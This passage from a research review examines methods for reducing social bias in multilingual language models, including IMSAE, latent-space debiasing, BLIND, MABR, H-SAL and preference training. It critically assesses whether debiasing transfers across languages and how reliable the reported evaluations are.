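| Gender | Portuguese | 12.0 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 14.4 |

With data from all five languages, the race gap disappeared in English but rose from 1.0 to 12.3 points in Portuguese. The Portuguese test set is so small that this increase amounts to about four or five hateful tweets, so chance could explain it. Chance could also explain why the Portuguese gender gap fell from 12.0 to 6.8 points without Portuguese data, so that fall isn't reliable evidence of transfer.

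Data from the other four languages cut the English gap between age groups from 9.1 to 0.1 points, while SAL with English data left it at 9.5. This is puzzling, because if languages share only some directions, English data should work best for English. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the English results come from more than 8,000 test tweets.

One possible reason is that IMSAE removes more directions. Four languages form 15 groups, so the program can make 15 projections where SAL makes one. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the benefit comes from the other languages, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. It also describes the demographic tags as reliable because they come from user profiles, although face-analysis software guessed most of them.

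### Stack Exchange: fairer, but much less accurate

The researchers also tested IMSAE on MSEFair, their own dataset of English, Portuguese and Russian posts from Stack Exchange. A classifier predicts whether a post is helpful (at least four upvotes) or unhelpful (none). IMSAE is meant to remove information about the author's reputation on the site, defined as being in either the top 1% or the bottom 98% of users.

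Users earn reputation largely through upvotes, and it isn't a sensitive attribute like gender or race. The dataset therefore tests whether a method can remove information closely tied to the task, not whether it reduces social bias. The table gives mBERT's accuracy, followed by its TPR gap in percentage points.

| Posts | Before | SAL, own language | IMSAE, two other languages | IMSAE, all three languages |
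|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.5% / 10.7 | 63.2% / 1.3 | 63.3% / 1.4 | 63.1% / 1.2 |
| Portuguese | 78.3% / 16.2 | 58.7% / 1.4 | 58.6% / 1.7 | 58.5% / 0.6 |
| Russian | 70.0% / 18.0 | 58.1% / 2.9 | 69.4% / 17.9 | 57.7% / 3.3 |

IMSAE with all three languages nearly closed the Portuguese gap, but accuracy fell from 78.3% to 58.5% on a task where random guessing would give 50%. SAL lowered accuracy almost as much, so the drop is more likely due to the close link between reputation and upvotes than to the use of several languages.

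Without Russian data, the Russian gap barely changed. The researchers suggest that the Cyrillic script, the case system and the different word order hinder the transfer. Yet English and Russian data, which had no effect separately (16.1 with English, 16.2 with Russian), together cut the Portuguese gap to 1.7.

These results are hard to reconcile. If each language has one reputation direction, and removing the Portuguese one takes both English and Russian data, then the Portuguese direction must be a mixture of the English and Russian ones. The Russian direction is then also a mixture of the English and Portuguese ones, so data from those two languages should have closed the Russian gap.

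Real vectors may be more complicated than this. Still, for all eight models tested, accuracy and fairness in Portuguese are almost identical with and without Portuguese data. The figures would look the same if Portuguese posts had accidentally entered the runs meant to exclude them. The experiment should be rerun before it is treated as evidence that debiasing transfers.

### Making the languages match first

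*Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) also addresses the problem that representations in different languages match only partly. The researchers first map the representations from all the languages into a new space where translations lie close together, then debias there rather than collecting more directions.

They worked with Aya Expanse, a multilingual text generator with 8 billion parameters. When they plotted its vectors for 100 sentences in English, French, German and Dutch, the vectors clustered by language instead of by meaning. To bring translations closer together, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

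The training data were 152,938 sentences from TED talks, each available in all four languages. One encoder compresses the vectors from every language to 128 numbers, and each language has its own decoder to turn these numbers back into a full vector. For an English sentence with vector *x* and its Dutch translation with vector *y*, the training loss is:

$$L = L(x \to x) + L(x \to y) + L(y \to y) + L(y \to x)$$

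Each term measures the error in reconstructing the second vector from the first. The compressed English sentence must contain enough information to reconstruct both the English vector and the Dutch one, so the encoder has to keep what the two sentences have in common. In the researchers' plots of the new space, sentences with the same meaning overlapped.

To debias a sentence, the program encodes its vector as 128 numbers, applies Sent-Debias or INLP to them and decodes the result. The next table shows how far Aya Expanse's stereotype scores were from 50% after debiasing with English data, averaged over gender, race and religion.

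| Tested in | Before | Sent-Debias, original space | Sent-Debias, shared space | INLP, original space | INLP, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 11.39 | 10.00 | 13.61 | 7.50 |
| French | 16.94 | 16.11 | 9.44 | 15.28 | 10.56 |
| German | 11.39 | 11.67 | 6.94 | 13.33 | 6.67 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.11 | 7.78 | 16.67 | 5.83 |

Sent-Debias with English data did not change the Dutch score in the original space, but cut it to 7.78 in the shared space. The improvement was also large in French and German, and debiasing with French, German or Dutch data followed the same general pattern.

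These are the best transfer results for stereotypes in any of the studies, but damage to the model could produce similar scores. The researchers used the samples of 40 sentence pairs from Reusens and colleagues, and a model choosing at random would average about 6.3 on them. The German and Dutch scores in the shared space, between 5.83 and 7.78, are close to that, so they could come from an unbiased model or from one that has lost the information it needs to choose between the sentences.

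Compressing the vectors to 128 numbers might cause such a loss by itself. The researchers could have tested this by encoding and decoding the vectors without debiasing them, but they report no scores for that. In preliminary checks on three English tasks, such as recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing, performance changed by at most 1.3%. This makes severe damage in English less likely, though classifying a sentence takes less information than choosing its next word. They report no such checks in French, German or Dutch.

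The method also still relies on term lists. The researchers used Reusens and colleagues' lists for all four languages, although transfer requires a list only in the source language. A new target language would instead need its own decoder and translated sentences to train the encoder. The researchers didn't test how many sentences would be enough, or whether the method works outside these four European languages.

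### What happens to the quality of the language

A debiased model is of little use to Dutch speakers if it writes bad Dutch or answers in English. Neither Reusens and colleagues nor *Bias Beyond English* checked for such problems. The IMSAE team measured accuracy in each language, which is the right check for classifiers but doesn't show how well a model writes.

The most thorough check comes from Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They fine-tuned text generators on English data to reduce either stereotypes or toxicity, then tested them in up to 19 other languages. They measured whether a model continued a sentence in the same language, how fluent and varied its writing was, and how well it answered questions.

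They began with seven models but dropped three that often used the wrong language even before debiasing. Llama 3, for example, used the prompt's language only 15.1% of the time. The remaining four were Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two versions of Aya.

One debiasing method used Panda, a set of 95,000 English sentences designed to counter biases, including age and gender biases. Fine-tuning on these sentences reduced stereotypes in the other languages in nearly all cases, on three tests. But the models became much worse at answering questions, used the wrong language more often and repeated themselves more.

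The other method used only 1,100 English prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and trained the models to favour the preferred ones. It reduced bias on all three tests only in the two Aya models. Their writing in other languages became more varied but less fluent.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that whenever debiasing or detoxification transferred successfully, at least one measure of language quality got worse. In one example, Llama 3.1 stopped giving a toxic reply to a German prompt, but it also stopped replying in German.

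Their results come from fine-tuning, so they don't show that Sent-Debias or IMSAE has the same side effects. But they do show why a better stereotype score in another language isn't enough evidence that debiasing transferred. In English, fine-tuning on Panda mainly reduced age and gender bias, but in the other languages it also reduced most other kinds. Fairness may spread further across languages than within one, or the model may have become worse at those languages and so express its stereotypes less consistently.

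Transfer was also weaker in languages with less text, such as Maltese and Catalan. For toxicity, the amount of text available online in a language predicted how much that language benefited in all the models except Aya. The evidence for stereotypes is weaker, partly because the test covered only eight languages besides English.

Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend debiasing a model in the language people will use it in, particularly if it was trained on little text in that language. They acknowledge that translating English datasets is often the only way to get the necessary data.

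## Debiasing with neither term lists nor demographic labels

BLIND and MABR debias classifiers using only the labelled examples that any classifier needs for its task. A third method, H-SAL, also uses what authors write about themselves in their profiles. All three should be easier to move to a new language than a method that needs a term list or demographic labels, but their developers tested them only on English text.

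### BLIND gives less weight to easy examples

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, assume that classifiers use gender or race as a shortcut. For example, if most nurses in the training data are women, the word "she" makes "nurse" easy to guess. Training should therefore depend less on the examples where such shortcuts work.

To find these examples without knowing anyone's gender, they train a second, smaller classifier alongside the main one. This "success detector" receives the main model's vector for a text, but not the correct label, and predicts whether the main model will classify the text correctly. If the detector predicts this well, Orgad and Belinkov assume that the main model relied on something simple, and they reduce the example's weight in the loss:

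$$L = -(1 - p_d)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Here *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability that the main model gives to the correct label, and *p<sub>d</sub>* is the probability that the detector gives to the actual outcome, success or failure. The setting *γ* controls the strength of the correction. With *γ* = 2, an example has a weight of 0.25 if the detector gives both outcomes equal probability (*p<sub>d</sub>* = 0.5) and 0.01 if it gives the actual outcome a high probability (*p<sub>d</sub>* = 0.9).

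They tested BLIND on classifying tweets as positive or negative, with dialect as a proxy for the author's race, and on predicting occupations from the online biographies in *Bias in Bios*. The table gives accuracy, then the TPR gap in percentage points, averaged so that larger gaps count more. DeBERTa is a newer variant of BERT.

| Method | Tweets, BERT | Tweets, DeBERTa | Biographies, BERT | Biographies, DeBERTa |
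|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 77.9% / 26.7 | 77.5% / 27.0 | 86.4% / 13.6 | 86.4% / 13.4 |
| BLIND | 76.1% / 24.0 | 78.2% / 24.3 | 82.6% / 13.7 | 83.5% / 12.3 |
| Same weighting, with demographic labels | 76.2% / 12.4 | 76.6% / 17.7 | 83.4% / 12.2 | 82.9% / 11.3 |
| Deleting names and gender words | not tested | not tested | 86.3% / 12.3 | 85.8% / 10.7 |

BLIND narrowed the gap on tweets by about a tenth, compared with a third to a half when the same weighting used demographic labels. On biographies, BLIND left BERT's gap unchanged and lowered accuracy by nearly four points, though it improved some other fairness measures. Deleting names and listed gender words narrowed the gap more and hardly affected accuracy, so in English a term list worked better than BLIND by this measure.

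The success detector's contribution is also doubtful. When Orgad and Belinkov trained it on random labels as a control, DeBERTa's gap on tweets still fell from 27.0 to 25.3. This drop was more than half as large as BLIND's, though it was not statistically significant. The real detector correctly predicted whether BERT would succeed for 76% of tweets and 85% of biographies. A detector that always predicted success would have done almost as well, because BERT trained with BLIND was correct on about 76.1% of tweets and 82.6% of biographies.

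BLIND reduced the weight of 94% of the tweets and 95% of the biographies that BERT already classified correctly. Orgad and Belinkov attribute its effect mainly to these easy examples.

### MABR looks for shortcuts at every layer

BERT processes a text in 12 layers, and BLIND's detector uses only the final vectors. Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, attach a detector to every layer. They expect lower layers to encode simple associations, such as "nurse" with "she", and higher ones to encode subtler links, such as leadership with men.

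Their method has three steps:

1. They train the main model and the detectors together for one pass through the data.
2. The program marks an example as biased if a detector is confident enough that the main model will succeed. It also marks every example that the main model gets wrong, because the detectors mostly find easy cases.
3. At each layer, another small classifier, called a discriminator, learns to separate marked from unmarked examples, while the main model learns to make them indistinguishable.

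The third step is adversarial training, but with these marks in place of demographic labels. It changes the parameters *θ* of the main model's encoder, the part that turns text into vectors, as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\partial L_{main}}{\partial \theta} - \sum_{l} \frac{\partial L^{l}_{adv}}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

*L<sub>main</sub>* is the loss on the actual task, *L<sup>l</sup><sub>adv</sub>* is the loss of the discriminator at layer *l*, and *η* is the step size. Because of the minus sign inside the brackets, each step makes the main model better at its task and the discriminators worse at theirs.

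Yin and colleagues used the same two English tasks. The table again gives accuracy and the TPR gap.

| Method | Tweets, BERT | Tweets, RoBERTa | Biographies, BERT | Biographies, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 77.1% / 24.3 | 77.9% / 26.1 | 86.9% / 13.5 | 86.3% / 13.2 |
| INLP, with demographic labels | 75.3% / 19.8 | 64.7% / 8.8 | 85.7% / 13.1 | 85.1% / 12.3 |
| BLIND | 75.9% / 20.2 | 74.1% / 21.3 | 82.6% / 13.6 | 83.9% / 12.3 |
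| MABR | 76.6% / 13.7 | 76.3% / 12.6 | 85.7% / 10.1 | 85.2% / 10.9 |

MABR roughly halved the gap on tweets and lost less than two points of accuracy, a much better result than BLIND's. Using several layers reduced BERT's gap on biographies from 12.8 to 10.1.

The comparison with other methods is less certain. For BERT on biographies, Yin and colleagues report the same values as Orgad and Belinkov on one fairness measure, to three decimal places, for all five methods that both papers cover. For the second model, the values differ by at most 0.003, although one paper's tables name RoBERTa and the other's DeBERTa. New training runs would be unlikely to match so closely, so at least some of the comparison figures probably come from the earlier paper. Small differences in set-up would not easily explain MABR's large advantage on tweets, but another team should repeat the experiment.

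### H-SAL uses what people write about themselves

H-SAL replaces demographic labels with profile texts. A user who writes "I am a native speaker of American English" reveals something about nationality without filling in a form. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, build on SAL, the method that removes the directions in which a model's vectors vary most with a label. They keep the procedure but put the vector of the author's self-description, *h<sub>i</sub>*, where the label used to be:

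$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^{\top}$$

As before, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of text *i*. The program then removes the 50 directions in which texts and self-descriptions vary together most strongly. A self-description can contain clues to many characteristics, so H-SAL can address several biases at once.

This works only if self-descriptions are related to the sensitive attribute. Shao and colleagues derive their guarantee from a rule about three quantities. If the first correlates with the second at *a*, the second with the third at *b*, and no pair is negatively correlated, then the first and third correlate at least at:

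$$f(a, b) = \max\left\{0,\; ab - \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}\right\}$$

With *a* = *b* = 0.9, the minimum is 0.62, but with *a* = *b* = 0.7 it is 0. In their data, a classifier could guess gender from self-descriptions with 62% to 75% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Even 75% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6, so the rule guarantees nothing about gender unless the other correlation is above roughly 0.8. H-SAL may still work below that level, but this can only be shown by experiment.

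The experiment used answers from four English-language Stack Exchange sites, one of which is about the English language. A classifier predicted whether other users had found an answer helpful. The table gives the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between writers of different genders or countries, averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B.

| Attribute | Site | Before | 50 random directions removed | SAL, with labels | H-SAL |
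|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender | Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Gender | Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender | English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Country | Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country | Mathematics | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Country | Super User | 7.0 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Country | English | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

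H-SAL worked well for country on the three technical sites, and on two of them it did better than SAL with the actual labels. But H-SAL had an advantage in that comparison because it removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only about as many as there were groups. Shao and colleagues didn't test INLP, which uses labels and can also remove many directions. H-SAL also lowered accuracy more than SAL did. On the mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

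The gender results show very little. The classifier was right only 54% to 59% of the time before debiasing, so it had barely learned the task. On Super User, where the gap was largest, the test data had 188 entries per gender. If half of them were helpful answers, a change of 1.2 points would be about one answer.

### Checking the result still takes labels

None of these methods distinguishes a social shortcut from any other. A slur can make a hateful tweet easy to classify, and BLIND gives less weight to the examples from which the classifier learns what the slur means. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors favour texts with simple sentence structure, which has nothing to do with race or gender. The methods can also miss a bias that doesn't make the classifier's success easy to predict or, with H-SAL, one that doesn't show up in people's profiles.

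The settings chosen for BLIND and MABR kept accuracy above 95% and 98% of its maximum, respectively, to limit the loss of useful information. These thresholds protect the filter's overall performance, but they can't reveal a bias that the method missed. Orgad and Belinkov address that concern better by showing that race and gender generally became harder to read from BERT's vectors as *γ* increased, although the method had never received either label. They also argue that BLIND might reduce biases that nobody has thought to look for, which is possible but can't be confirmed without labels for those biases.

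They accept the remaining objection. They write that BLIND could create "a false sense of confidence", so they advise collecting a small validation set with demographic labels. They also say it is unclear how well BLIND would work in languages with many word forms. Shao and colleagues also warn that a smaller gap on their test doesn't guarantee fairness elsewhere.

The validation set may need to be fairly large. If a filter finds about 75% of hateful tweets, measuring the TPR gap between men and women to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require about 580 hateful tweets by each gender. The Portuguese, Polish and Italian parts of the Twitter corpus each contain fewer than 1,160 hateful tweets in total, so this check would have been impossible in three of the corpus's five languages.

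Creating demographic labels can also require a term list. To check H-SAL, Shao and colleagues inferred gender by matching display names to a register of baby names from England and Wales. The same check in Finnish or Hindi would need its own list of names, although H-SAL itself would not.

### Training chat models on preferred answers

Developers of chat models mostly rely on another kind of data. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, decide which is better, and train the model to favour it. A common technique is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

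$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer to prompt *x*, and *π<sub>ref</sub>* is the probability before training. The preferred answer is *y<sub>+</sub>* and the rejected one is *y<sub>−</sub>*. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the loss. At the start the loss is 0.693. With *β* = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers it to 0.626.

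DPO needs neither a term list nor demographic labels, but someone has to judge the answers in each language. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used other models for most of this judging. Native speakers of eight languages wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language and marked whether the harm was "global" or "local". One local example, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't receive an education. The researchers took 100 prompts per language, had a language model produce variations, generated two answers to each, and had GPT-4 choose the better one.

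They used the results to train an early version of Aya 23 in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Fine-tuning on preferred answers followed by DPO reduced harmful answers by 54.7%. Fine-tuning alone reduced them slightly more, by 56.6%, but did less well on the general quality of the answers. On the prompts written by native speakers, the reduction was 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but only 32.1% in French, where harmful answers to local prompts became more frequent.

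GPT-4 chose the preferred answers for training and also judged these results. Human raters who checked a sample found harm in 56.7% of answers before training and 30.5% after it, while GPT-4's figures were 30.8% and 14.4%. The human ratings still confirmed a large improvement.

### Less toxicity does not mean fewer stereotypes

Early multilingual work of this kind mostly targeted toxicity (insults, threats and other abusive language). *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) used translated data to compare fine-tuning with methods that retrieve examples while the model writes. Li and colleagues (2024) found that DPO on English data also made models less toxic in other languages.

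A model can repeat a stereotype without using toxic language. "Women are bad drivers" contains no insult or threat, and a model that refuses to answer the question about the Badjao may still generate text in other contexts that assumes they are uneducated. When Neplenbroek and colleagues measured toxicity and stereotyping in seven chat models in languages other than English, Aya 23 was the most toxic but had the third-lowest stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs.

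Stereotypes and toxicity also responded to different training. Fine-tuning on the Panda sentences reduced stereotypes, but fine-tuning on harmless comments from news websites made the models more toxic. Only DPO reduced toxicity, and it did so in every model, but it reliably reduced stereotypes only in the two Aya models. This may be partly because Neplenbroek and colleagues had 25,000 preference examples about toxicity and only 1,100 about bias. They suggest that a larger bias set might have worked as well.

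*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) offers some support for this. The researchers trained three chat models with DPO on 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. Bias fell in every setting they tried, though by less when the text already contained the answer to the question. But the most direct multilingual evidence on preference training and stereotypes still seems to come from Neplenbroek and colleagues, who used only English training data.

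Safety training in general also leaves stereotypes in place. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) asked four safety-trained models to write debates in seven languages. The models attached stereotypes about religion to Arabs in 94.8% of cases in English, but to Indians in 62.1% of cases in Hindi. The share of stereotypes about backwardness aimed at Africans rose from 58.4% in English to 77.3% in Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts named the groups, so the figures don't show how often models would bring up these stereotypes unprompted. They do suggest that English preference data would miss some of the stereotypes that matter most in Hindi.

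### Bias in chat models differs between languages

Liang gave GPT-4 the same translated questions in five languages and concluded that it was more biased in Arabic and Spanish than in English and Chinese. The questions came from BBQ, a bias benchmark on which 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype. On gender questions without enough information to answer, GPT-4 scored 0.22 in Arabic and 0.16 in both Chinese and French.

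When the text contained the answer, the gender scores rose to 0.60 in Arabic, 0.53 in English and 0.51 in French. These higher scores are probably misleading. On nationality, GPT-4 answered more than 90% of such questions correctly in every language, yet most of its bias scores were 0.50 or more. If the stereotype were the right answer to half of the questions, scores at that accuracy could be at most 0.2. Liang used only the first 100 questions on each topic, so the stereotype may not have been the right answer to half of them.

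A second test asked GPT-4 to match words with groups, for example by assigning words about weddings or offices to "Julia" or "Ben". Age bias, the weakest in the BBQ questions, was the strongest here, with scores above 0.75 in every language. The ranking of languages also depends on the test. English, which had looked fairly unbiased, showed strong associations in this one, while French scored below 0.1 for gender and religion.

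Translation may also have affected Liang's results, because DeepL produced all the non-English versions. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoided this problem by collecting 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French or German. Six models each completed every post ten times by choosing between two groups. The score is 0 if the choices split evenly and 1 if they are always the same. The average score was 0.250 in English, 0.284 in French, 0.315 in Spanish and 0.319 in German, and every model scored lowest in English.

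Random choices would average 0.246 on this measure, so the English result shows hardly any consistent preference. A high score can mean that a model prefers either the stereotype or its opposite. The posts also cover different subjects in different languages, and the country mattered almost as much as the language, with averages of 0.220 for Canadian posts and 0.279 for Australian ones. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

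Research on how such models work internally helps explain why one correction may not work everywhere. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, researchers split the vectors of three models into simpler features, picked those most closely linked to stereotyped answers, and switched them off one at a time. Only 6% to 18% of the features had the same kind of effect across languages. Switching some off reduced bias, while switching others off increased it.

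Switching off many neurons together had a clearer effect. Gamboa and colleagues looked for neurons that made a model prefer "Women" to "Men" in sentences such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", then set them to zero. Across English, Chinese, German and Filipino, the average BBQ score fell from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama 3.1, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma 3 and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo 3. A model that answered at random would also score about 0, so Llama's score is hard to interpret without knowing its accuracy. The method needs no demographic labels, but it needs pairs of stereotyped and contrasting sentences in each language, which take more work to produce than a term list.

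Companies that make the leading chat models describe their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performs similarly to earlier models on prompts about "bias and integrity", and it lists multilingual work among the capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 5. Neither statement shows how strongly these models stereotype people in any particular language.
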